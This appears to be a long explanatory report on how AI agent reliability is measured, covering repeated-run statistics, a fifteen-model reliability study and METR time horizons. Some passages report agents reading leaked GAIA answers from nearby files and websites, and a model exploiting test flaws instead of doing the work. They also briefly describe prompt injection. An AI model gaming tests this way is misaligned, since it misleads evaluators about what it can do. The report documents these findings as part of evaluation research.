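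Another simple measure is the number of distinct action sequences in ten runs. Mehta's four question-answering agents averaged between 2.3 and 4.2, depending on the model (2.0 to 4.2 in an earlier version of the paper), and Yagubyan's agents averaged between 1.6 and 3.3. Mehta's agents were correct 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% of the time where they used four or more. After Mehta adjusted for question difficulty, the relationship between the number of sequences and accuracy weakened for three models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

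The wording of the final reply is a poor measure of consistency, because runs that do the same work usually word their replies differently. In Yagubyan's study, fewer than 5% of final replies matched exactly, even when the runs used the same tools in the same order.

### How many runs are enough

A few runs can show that an agent is erratic, but not that it is highly dependable. Ten successes in ten runs rule out only success rates below about 74%, with 95% confidence, and twenty in twenty rule out only those below about 86%. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has an 82% chance of passing all 20 runs, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 98% chance, so a perfect score barely distinguishes them.

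Over 10,000 requests, an agent with a 99% success rate would fail about 100 times, and one with a 99.9% success rate about ten times. By the "rule of three", if an agent completes n runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so 300 successes in a row are enough to support a claim of 99%. But an agent with a true success rate of 99.9% would fail this test about a quarter of the time, by having at least one failure in 300 runs.

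A test that reliably separates an agent with a 99% success rate from one with a 99.9% success rate needs about 630 runs, with two or fewer failures counting as a pass. The 99% agent would fail this test about 95% of the time, and the 99.9% agent would pass about 97% of the time. This assumes that the runs are independent and that each agent's chance of success stays the same throughout.

Repeating the same tasks is not a substitute for testing more tasks. Twenty runs of one refund request show how well an agent handles that request, but provide little evidence about other kinds of request. Li and colleagues did 10,140 runs with Claude Opus 5. If those runs had been independent samples of the work, the standard error of the model's accuracy would have been about 0.5 percentage points. When the team resampled whole tasks to calculate the uncertainty, the standard error was 1.9 points.

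With fewer tasks, pass^k can be very uncertain. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of healthcare administration, ran each agent three times on 75 tasks. The model GLM-5.1 had a pass^3 of 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 20%. The ranking of models can also depend on chance. Mehta repeatedly drew one run per question from the recorded data for four models, and 29.3% of these simulated evaluations ranked the models differently from the full set of ten runs.

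At very high success rates, errors in the test can outnumber the agent's own. One wrong answer key in a set of 507 tasks produces a failure rate of about 0.2%, twice that of an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time. METR does not publish time horizons at a 99% success rate for a similar reason. An accurate figure would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could change the result substantially.

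## What fifteen models scored on repetition, rewording, faults and self-assessment

Repeated runs test only one of the four aspects of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues measured all four in 15 models and presented the results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They concluded that reliability had improved only slightly during two years of rapid gains in accuracy. Reliability did lag behind accuracy in their scores, but the size of its improvement depends heavily on how one measures it.

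### Models, tasks and tests

The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and were released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Each model attempted two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, run code or read attached files, and the agent chooses where and how to look. An answer counts only if it matches the reference answer, and people typically get more than 90% right. The second set is the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known errors. For these, the agent has a fixed list of tools and a written policy.

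According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions, at temperature zero where the provider allows it. GPT-4o then rewrote each request in five ways to imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In another test, a program simulated timeouts, server errors and similar faults in 20% of tool calls. In a third, the tools returned the same information in a different format, so a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records of the runs for broken rules.

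The researchers calculated twelve measures from these tests. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Aspect | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use each kind of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether runs take the same actions in the same sequence |
| | Resources | Whether runs have similar cost, time and number of calls |
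| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy with simulated faults, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded requests, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successful runs get higher confidence than failed ones |
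| | Brier score | How close each confidence rating is to the actual result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs without a broken rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Outcomes, actions and resources each make up a third of the consistency score, and the predictability score is the Brier score alone. The average excludes safety because good results elsewhere could hide a rare catastrophic failure.

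The team publishes the results in the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* (2026). In late November 2026, the tracker still included no models released after May, so it had no scores for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, both of which Microsoft tested. The table below gives averages over the two benchmarks for nine of the 15 models. The scores for the two Claude Opus models are inferred, fairly safely, from the paper's remarks about their calibration.

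| Model | Released | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 62.2% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Apr 2025 | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 46.7% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
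| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 79.1% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 2026 | 79.0% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 71.1% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

### Leaked answers in GAIA

In the early experiments, agents could find the answers to GAIA questions in two ways. The scaffold gave the agent only the question from a file, but the agent could open the folder that held the file, which also included the correct answer. Agents with web access often went straight to a site that hosts a copy of the questions and answers. The file paths of attachments contained the benchmark's name, which made such searches easier.

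For the final version, the team removed the answers from the files and the name from the paths, and blocked common sites that host GAIA. They also repaired faults that had held the agents back, such as a missing software component that made the agent fail every task with an .xlsx spreadsheet. Removing leaked answers lowers accuracy while the repairs raise it, so nobody can tell from the totals how much cheating raised the early scores. Scores from the preprint and the final version are therefore not comparable. An agent could also still find a copy of GAIA on a site the team did not block.

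### Repetition

For each task, outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent's score is the average over tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four have the same outcome, and 0.04 if only three do.

The preprint's formula for outcome consistency gave a score of 0 to every task whose runs did not all succeed or all fail. It divided the observed variation between runs by the largest variation possible at that success rate, then subtracted the result from 1. But it calculated the observed variation with a correction for small samples, which made the ratio 1.25 for any mixed result in five runs. This made the score negative, and the software replaced it with 0. Four readers independently noticed the mistake. An early results page, *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives an outcome consistency of 0.538,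 which is just the share of tasks whose runs all agreed (14 of 26).

The corrected measure still flatters erratic agents, because a few runs can agree by luck. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a true consistency of 0. Over five runs, however, it has a 2/32 chance of scoring 1, a 10/32 chance of scoring 0.36 and a 20/32 chance of scoring 0.04, for an average of 0.2. In general, if the true consistency is C, the expected score from K runs is

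C + (1 − C) / K

With five runs, an average score of 0.60 therefore corresponds to a true consistency of about 0.50, and a score of 0.90 corresponds to about 0.88.

The inflation is larger on τ-bench because the tracker's scores fit three runs per task, not the five the paper describes. *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs of each task would make 130, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 79.5%. With three runs, an agent that flips a coin averages 0.33.

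Little data separates the models' outcome consistency scores. GPT-5.5's score of 0.829 means that its three runs agreed on 21 of the 26 tasks. The 0.795 in *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* corresponds to 20 tasks and the 0.761 in *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 19, so the oldest model in the study and one of the newest differ by two tasks.

An agent that consistently fails can score as high on outcome consistency as one that consistently succeeds. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku answered only 12.9% of the questions correctly, yet its outcome consistency in Princeton's results was 0.84. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 had the same score with accuracies of 68.5% and 73.3%. This is because outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is the agent's accuracy. That minimum is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku but 0 for an agent that answers half the questions correctly, so a weak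 model that improves may first become less consistent.

Comparing agents with similar accuracy is fairer. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of the GAIA questions correctly, not far below Opus 4.5, but its outcome consistency was 0.60. When asked the same question twice, it was much more likely than Opus 4.5 to give one right answer and one wrong one.

Different temperature settings also weaken the comparison between old and new models. Users cannot set the temperature of models that reason at length before answering, which include several of the newest, so the team left those on their default settings and ran the others at zero. This probably explains a small part of the results at most, because Bjarnason and colleagues found in their coding experiments that a temperature of zero only slightly delays the point at which runs diverge.

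Rabanser and colleagues also compared the actions in successful runs. Agents scored higher for using the same mix of actions (0.77 to 0.90) than for taking them in the same order (0.58 to 0.78), and the researchers concluded that agents are consistent in what they do but vary in when they do it. But the two scores have different scales, and a gap between them can appear without any change of order. Suppose one run searches twice and then books, and another searches only once before booking. Their similarity in order is 0.67 by the edit-distance formula that Yagubyan also used, while their similarity in action mix is at least 0.85.

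Resource use varied most on GAIA. GPT-5.5 had a resource score of 0.61 on that benchmark, which means that quantities such as cost and time typically varied by about half their average from run to run, compared with about 17% on τ-bench. For a company with a fixed budget or a time limit, that variation is a problem even when every answer is right.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and were sometimes less consistent. The researchers suggest that a more capable model has more ways to solve a task, so its approach varies more between runs.

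### Rewording

Prompt robustness is accuracy on the reworded requests divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that solves 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the reworded ones scores 0.9.

On GAIA, the latest models improved considerably on this measure, although the paper describes their progress as modest. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.77 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.96. A score of 0.77 means that the model lost almost a quarter of its correct answers when the wording changed. GPT-5.2 scored 0.73 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.91. The tracker's *Provider* page for Google shows a rise from 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.88 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google's Pro models improved less, from 0.82 to 0.86.

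Rewording generally hurt performance less on τ-bench than on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a reworded airline request still leads to one of a few valid sequences of tool calls. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a different web search, and later steps build on its results. This explanation fits GPT-5.5, which lost nothing on τ-bench, but not Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored slightly lower on τ-bench (0.84) than on GAIA (0.86).

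Some of the rewordings may have changed more than the style. In one published example, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The reworded question is about the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. A rewording that dropped a detail would make the task harder. The procedure filtered out very short rewordings, but the paper does not describe anyone checking that the meaning had stayed the same.

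The ratio also compares totals, so it can miss changes on individual tasks. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks with the original wording and a different 60 with the new wording, it scores 1, although many users would get a different result by rephrasing their request. The cap of 1 can also make an agent look more sensitive to wording than it is. An agent unaffected by wording will sometimes do slightly worse on the reworded tasks by chance, which lowers its score, but doing slightly better cannot raise its score above 1.

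In the AgentDiff experiments, changes in presentation alone disrupted an agent's reasoning. This is consistent with the GAIA results, although the experiments compared agents' steps rather than their success. Yagubyan's result on vague requests is only loosely related, because a vague request leaves out information that a good rewording would keep.

The Princeton researchers count translation as a kind of rewording, but they tested only in English. They cite Bogavelli and colleagues (2026), who tested models for business applications across formats and languages, as evidence that models are sensitive to variations in their input. An agent that scores well on English rewordings may therefore do worse for customers who write in Spanish or Hindi.

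### Faults and changed tools

Most models scored close to 1 for fault robustness, and Rabanser and colleagues concluded that agents handle technical failures gracefully. GPT-5.2 was the main exception, scoring 0.62 on GAIA.

But far fewer faults reached the agent than the 20% figure suggests. In the published code, the program that simulates a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail in only 10.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so about 2% of tool calls returned an error to the agent. In a run with ten tool calls, the agent would see at least one error only about a fifth of the time, and it could then try again itself.

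Most of the failed runs in Microsoft's tests nevertheless involved a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup. Those errors arose during the work, and some probably came from the agent's own mistakes, such as searching for a record under the wrong name. Repeating the same call usually fixes a timeout, but it does not fix that kind of mistake. The two studies are compatible if agents cope well with brief outages and badly with errors that require them to change their approach.

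Changes in format also did little harm. Most models scored above 0.9 on average, and the lowest average was 0.82. The changes were simple, such as renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber", writing dates differently or wrapping a result in an extra layer. The researchers did not test larger changes that agents meet in practice, such as a restructured database, a new version of a tool or a document with a new layout.

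They also excluded deliberate attacks, so the Princeton robustness scores apply only to accidental changes. An agent that reads text from strangers also faces prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in a web page or an email in the hope that the agent will treat them as part of its task. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, judges that the model resists prompt injection better than Opus 4.6 does. But Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who found that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past it. An agent may therefore improve against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

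### Self-assessment

An agent is more useful if it recognises its own failures, because its confidence can then help a company decide which cases to hand to people. The study measures this ability in three ways.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the success rate. The researchers sort runs into ten groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, average the gaps weighted by group size, and subtract the result from 1. Discrimination is how well confidence separates runs that succeed from runs that fail. To measure it, they pair every successful run with every failed one and calculate the share of pairs in which the successful run has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where success counts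 as 1 and failure as 0.

The paper gives the example of two code-review agents. The first always reports 70% confidence, while the second reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If both are right 70% of the time, they score as follows.

| | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports 70% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Reports 95% or 30% | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

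The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings do not help identify its mistakes. The second is slightly miscalibrated, but a threshold of 50% would catch all of its errors.

Average calibration improved over the two years, from 0.36 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.93 for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored 0.97 on GAIA, so its confidence there was off by about three percentage points on average. Opus 4.7 dropped to 0.76 because it was underconfident, and it was the only model that was consistently so. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but it would send more correct work to human reviewers than necessary.

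Some of the apparent progress in predictability comes from accuracy alone. If an agent reports 100% confidence after every run, both its calibration and its Brier score equal its accuracy. Google's Flash models come close to doing this on τ-bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an accuracy of 59.0%, a calibration of 0.60 and a Brier score of 0.60. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an accuracy of 80.8%, a calibration of 0.81 and a Brier score of 0.82, but its discrimination was 0.52, little better than guessing. The newer model looks much more predictable because it fails less often, but it is no better at telling its failures from its successes.

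On GAIA, discrimination fell from 0.80 to 0.63 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, from 0.77 to 0.57 between the two Flash models, and from 0.80 to 0.76 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. On τ-bench, it improved from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 failed only 16 of its 78 runs there, so its score depends on very few failures. Discrimination tends to get harder as agents improve, because the obvious failures disappear first. That may explain some of the decline, but it doesn't help a user who needs to find the remaining errors.

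An outside review of the preprint on PREreview objects that these scores depend on self-reported confidence, which can change with the wording of the question. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because someone using a commercial model usually can't see its internal probabilities, and training a separate predictor requires labelled data. Their results therefore describe what a customer gets by asking the agent how sure it is, and other methods might find failures more reliably.

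### Broken rules

On τ-bench, GPT-4o checked whether the agent had changed a booking without authorization, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped an identity check, exposed personal data or let a customer talk it out of the airline's policy. It rated each violation's severity, and the researchers converted the ratings to weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score is

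1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

where only the worst violation in each run counts.

By their compliance scores, Claude 3 Haiku committed violations in 50 of its 78 runs and GPT-5.5 in only five, one of the largest improvements in the study. GPT-5.2 had already got down to four, so nearly all of the progress came before the latest generation. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations.

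GPT-5.5's remaining violations were not much milder than Claude 3 Haiku's. Their average severity was 0.60, somewhat worse than medium, compared with 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku. But only five GPT-5.5 runs had violations, so a single rating could change its average noticeably. According to the PREreview critique, nobody had established how reliable the judge, GPT-4o, was. GPT-4o is also older than most of the models it judged, and it may have missed subtle violations or flagged violations where there were none.

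### How much reliability improved

Accuracy in the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The gap between the two trends is much smaller when measured by how much still goes wrong, which a user may care about more. From Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.5, the share of failed runs fell by 70%, from 83.3% to 25.4%. The shortfall from a perfect reliability score fell by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13, which is a large improvement even though the score itself rose little.

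Comparing each model with an earlier one from the same family gives a similar picture.

| Models compared | Change in failure rate | Change in reliability shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | −58% | −44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | −45% | −20% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | −46% | −33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | −17% | +8% |

The researchers are right that reliability lagged, as it did in all four pairs. Their claim that the improvement was small holds for the two Claude models and, less clearly, for Google's Pro models, but it does not fit the other two pairs well. With so few tasks, a difference of 0.01 between two models, such as Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, is too small to mean anything.

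The tracker also states that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The two Opus scores, 0.84 and 0.85, are consistent with this. But the tracker's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it 0.79, against 0.72 for GPT-5.2. The statement can be true of GPT-5.5 only if it is being compared with GPT-5.2 (medium), a version of the older model that reasons for longer.

About 77% of the rise in the overall score from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.5 came from predictability, 19% from consistency and 4% from robustness. Robustness had little room to rise because Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.92, partly because the simulated faults and changed formats were easy to cope with. Harder tests could have shown much more progress or much less. Predictability rose steeply, but it can rise just because an agent succeeds more often, as with the Flash models.

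The choice of equal weights also affects the result. According to the PREreview critique, a financial company would care far more about harmful violations than about steady running costs, while a research assistant might have the opposite priorities. Rabanser and colleagues agree that users should look at the measures relevant to their own work. A company that needs an agent to flag its own mistakes would see almost no progress in the GAIA scores, while one that needs it to handle customers' different phrasings would see a lot.

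### Whether reliability follows from capability

The objection that sufficiently capable models will be consistent anyway also applies to calibration, since a model that always succeeds is perfectly calibrated if it always reports full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues compare this to saying that a classifier without errors cannot have a higher error rate for one group of people than for another. That is true, but it doesn't help with classifiers that do make errors. They expect agents to keep making errors for the foreseeable future, because researchers design harder benchmarks as models improve.

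The tracker's data support the objection more than this reply suggests. Across the 15 models, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92, though it is 0.76 on GAIA alone. Accuracy correlates most strongly with predictability (0.93), less with consistency (0.54) and least with robustness (0.31).

Part of the link between accuracy and reliability is arithmetic. Outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is accuracy, so an agent with 90% accuracy must score at least 0.64, and one with 99% accuracy at least 0.96. Overconfident agents also become better calibrated as they succeed more often. Developers who pursue only accuracy will therefore eventually get reliability on these two measures as well.

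The argument is much weaker for the other measures. High accuracy with one wording does not guarantee high accuracy with another. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest average accuracy of the 15 models, but its average discrimination is 0.54, so its confidence barely helps identify which runs failed. High accuracy does not guarantee low severity either, because an agent that rarely fails may still do serious damage when it does.

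Harder benchmarks also matter in practice, because companies give agents harder work as the agents become more capable. An agent that handles simple refunds dependably may then start handling disputed claims, where its accuracy is perhaps 65%. At that accuracy, models can still differ greatly in consistency, as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 did in Microsoft's tests.

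## How errors add up over long tasks

A disputed refund usually takes an agent more steps than a simple one, and the agent can make a mistake at every step. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake makes the task fail. Its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 10 steps about 90% of the time, 100 steps about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never.

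The formula also gives the longest task that the agent can complete with an overall success rate of at least s, which is ln s / ln p steps.

| Success per step | Longest task at 50% overall | Longest task at 99% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can handle tasks ten times as long. But at any error rate, the longest task an agent completes 99% of the time is about 1/69 as long as the longest it completes half the time.

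### Recovery, uneven steps and errors that lead to more errors

Real agents depart from this formula in several ways. They can repair some of their mistakes, for example by reading an error message and correcting the call that caused it. If the agent with 99% success per step notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Voting among several attempts at each step can have a similar effect.

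Models have become better at recovering from errors. In the March 2025 paper that introduced the time horizon, METR's researchers sorted failed runs by cause. A 2023 version of GPT-4 failed 31 runs, and in 12 of them it kept repeating an action that did not work. The newer o1 did this in only 2 of its 32 failed runs. Recovery was still a weak point of the 2026 models in Microsoft's tests.

Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 99.5% chance of success on each of 99 steps and a 50% chance on one other. The average is still 99%, but the agent completes all 100 steps only 30% of the time, compared with 37% if every step had a 99% chance. Making the hard step certain to succeed would double the completion rate to 61%, so an average success rate per step can hide which step is most worth improving.

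Differences in difficulty between whole tasks have the opposite effect, making success fall more slowly with length than the simple formula predicts. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99.9% of steps in half of its tasks and on 98% in the other half. It completes 52% of the 100-step tasks. If all tasks were alike, doubling their length would square this rate, reducing it to 27%. But the agent would complete 42% of the 200-step tasks, because it would still complete most of the easier ones.

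Finally, one error can make the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model was given a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model had to look up certain words and add their numbers to a running total. Most models were almost perfect in the first turn but became less accurate in later turns.

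To separate the effect of earlier mistakes from that of a longer text, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Accuracy in a late turn was lower when the history contained more errors. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was somewhat lower in the late turn than in the first, so length alone also reduced accuracy. Larger models were just as affected by earlier errors, but models that reason at length before answering largely avoided the effect. One of these, GPT-5, could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

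This effect matters only when the first mistake can still be corrected, because an agent that has just made an error is then less likely to act correctly. The malformed referral in Bellibatlu's tests, which the model repeated on its next try, fits this pattern. However, an addition exercise is much simpler than an agent's usual work, and tool results can reveal mistakes to an agent that a running total would not.

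### Two curves for success and task length

Most real tasks do not divide neatly into equal steps, so METR measures their length by the time a skilled person needs. METR described its method in detail in March 2026. About 230 tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours. To each model's results METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% to 0% as tasks get longer:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

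Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls with length. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 1/4. A model with β = 1 therefore has an 80% horizon one quarter as long as its 50% horizon. A smaller β makes the curve shallower and the gap between the two horizons larger.

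In METR's sense of a long task, the later steps depend on the earlier ones. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. In his model, the agent runs the same risk of failure for every minute that the task would take a person. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. If T50 is the 50% horizon, then

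success rate = 2^(−t/T50)

An agent's chance of success halves with every additional T50, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, just as a radioactive substance halves with every half-life. This is called a constant-hazard model because the risk of failure per unit of time, which engineers call the hazard, stays the same throughout the task. The model fits tasks made of many similar parts, all of which must go right. It has only one parameter, so the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is always about a third of T50.

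### The 99% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, show how much the choice of curve matters. METR puts the model's 50% horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces values from METR's data file, gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

Those two figures determine the logistic curve. The slope β is ln 4 divided by ln(719/70), with both horizons in minutes, or about 0.60. The 99% horizon is then 719 × (1/99)^(1/β) minutes, which is about 19 seconds. This result is sensitive to rounding. If the 80% horizon were 66 minutes instead of 70, the 99% horizon would be about 16 seconds.

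With the same 50% horizon, the constant-hazard model gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, more than thirty times as long. The table also includes two other curves METR tried, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model and a Weibull curve. The Weibull curve comes from the study of survival times and includes constant hazard as its simplest case.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
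|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 19 seconds |
| Logistic, same slope for all models | 8.4 h | 1 h 36 min | 2 minutes |
| Constant hazard, same 50% horizon | 12 h | 3 h 51 min | 10 minutes |
| Weibull, same 50% and 80% horizons | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 7 seconds |

The data give some reason to doubt the constant-hazard row, which predicts an 80% horizon more than three times as long as METR's estimate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from constant hazard by reanalysing results for 26 models with a more flexible curve. The difficulty of a task for AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Under constant hazard, a capable model would be almost ten times as likely to fail a 30-minute task as a 3-minute one.

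But rejecting constant hazard does not establish the 19-second figure. When METR tested each method's predictions on tasks left out of the fit, the logistic curve with a common slope did best, and the ordinary logistic and Weibull curves did about equally well. These three curves imply 99% horizons between 7 seconds and 2 minutes. They agree fairly well where there is plenty of data but differ at the success rates that matter to a customer who needs high reliability.

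METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because very short tasks are hard to design and reliable human times for them are hard to obtain. METR also found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so a few failures can distort the whole fit. If a model passes only 90% of a group of tasks for which the curve predicts 99.9%, the fitted curve becomes shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

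METR demonstrated the distortion by counting every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although the altered record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. By the same formula, the 99% horizon would rise from 19 seconds to about four minutes.

Occasional failures on easy tasks may also mean that an agent has no 99% horizon. If it fails more than 1% of even the simplest tasks because of tool faults, misread instructions or lapses unrelated to length, no task is short enough for it to reach 99%. METR tried a curve with a maximum success rate of 99.5%, a limit suggested by research on human errors in trivial tasks. Under that curve, no task would have a 99.9% success rate, however short. To find out whether such a limit exists and where it lies, researchers would have to run many easy tasks many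 times and count the failures.

Even the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, writes that she does not take the specific number literally. A handful of tasks can change the estimate substantially. Without the publicly available tasks, it falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well on a few public machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems.

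### The trend in late 2026

By spring 2026, the strongest models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Metavert reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. However, only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On tasks with checkable answers, public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. Those horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, faster than the roughly seven months measured on METR's first set of tasks between 2019 and 2025. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites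 a news report that gives a higher figure for the longest tasks, about a working week.

The rate at which time horizons double is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, repeated METR's calculations while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

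The human times are least reliable for long tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its earlier set in January, it had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the others. Faisal reports that most of the times in the November set are also estimates.

Judging whether a run succeeded has become difficult too. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, sometimes exploited flaws in the tests instead of doing the work. Metavert reports that the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

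METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons. Even if it does, how soon agents become dependable on longer tasks depends heavily on the starting point. If the 99% horizon was 10 minutes when Opus 4.6 was released and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach one hour in about nine months, in November 2026. If it was 19 seconds, reaching one hour would take about 27 months, until May 2028.

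Models did worse in the November tests when success was a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations that its own staff could use, and the staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

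Training offers one explanation. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a program checks many attempts and rewards the good ones. This training is much harder when nobody can define success precisely, or when results take a long time to appear, as with choosing a new research direction. An agent doing such work also gets fewer signs that it has made a mistake, so it has fewer chances to correct it during the run.

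### Success on real work at OpenAI and Google

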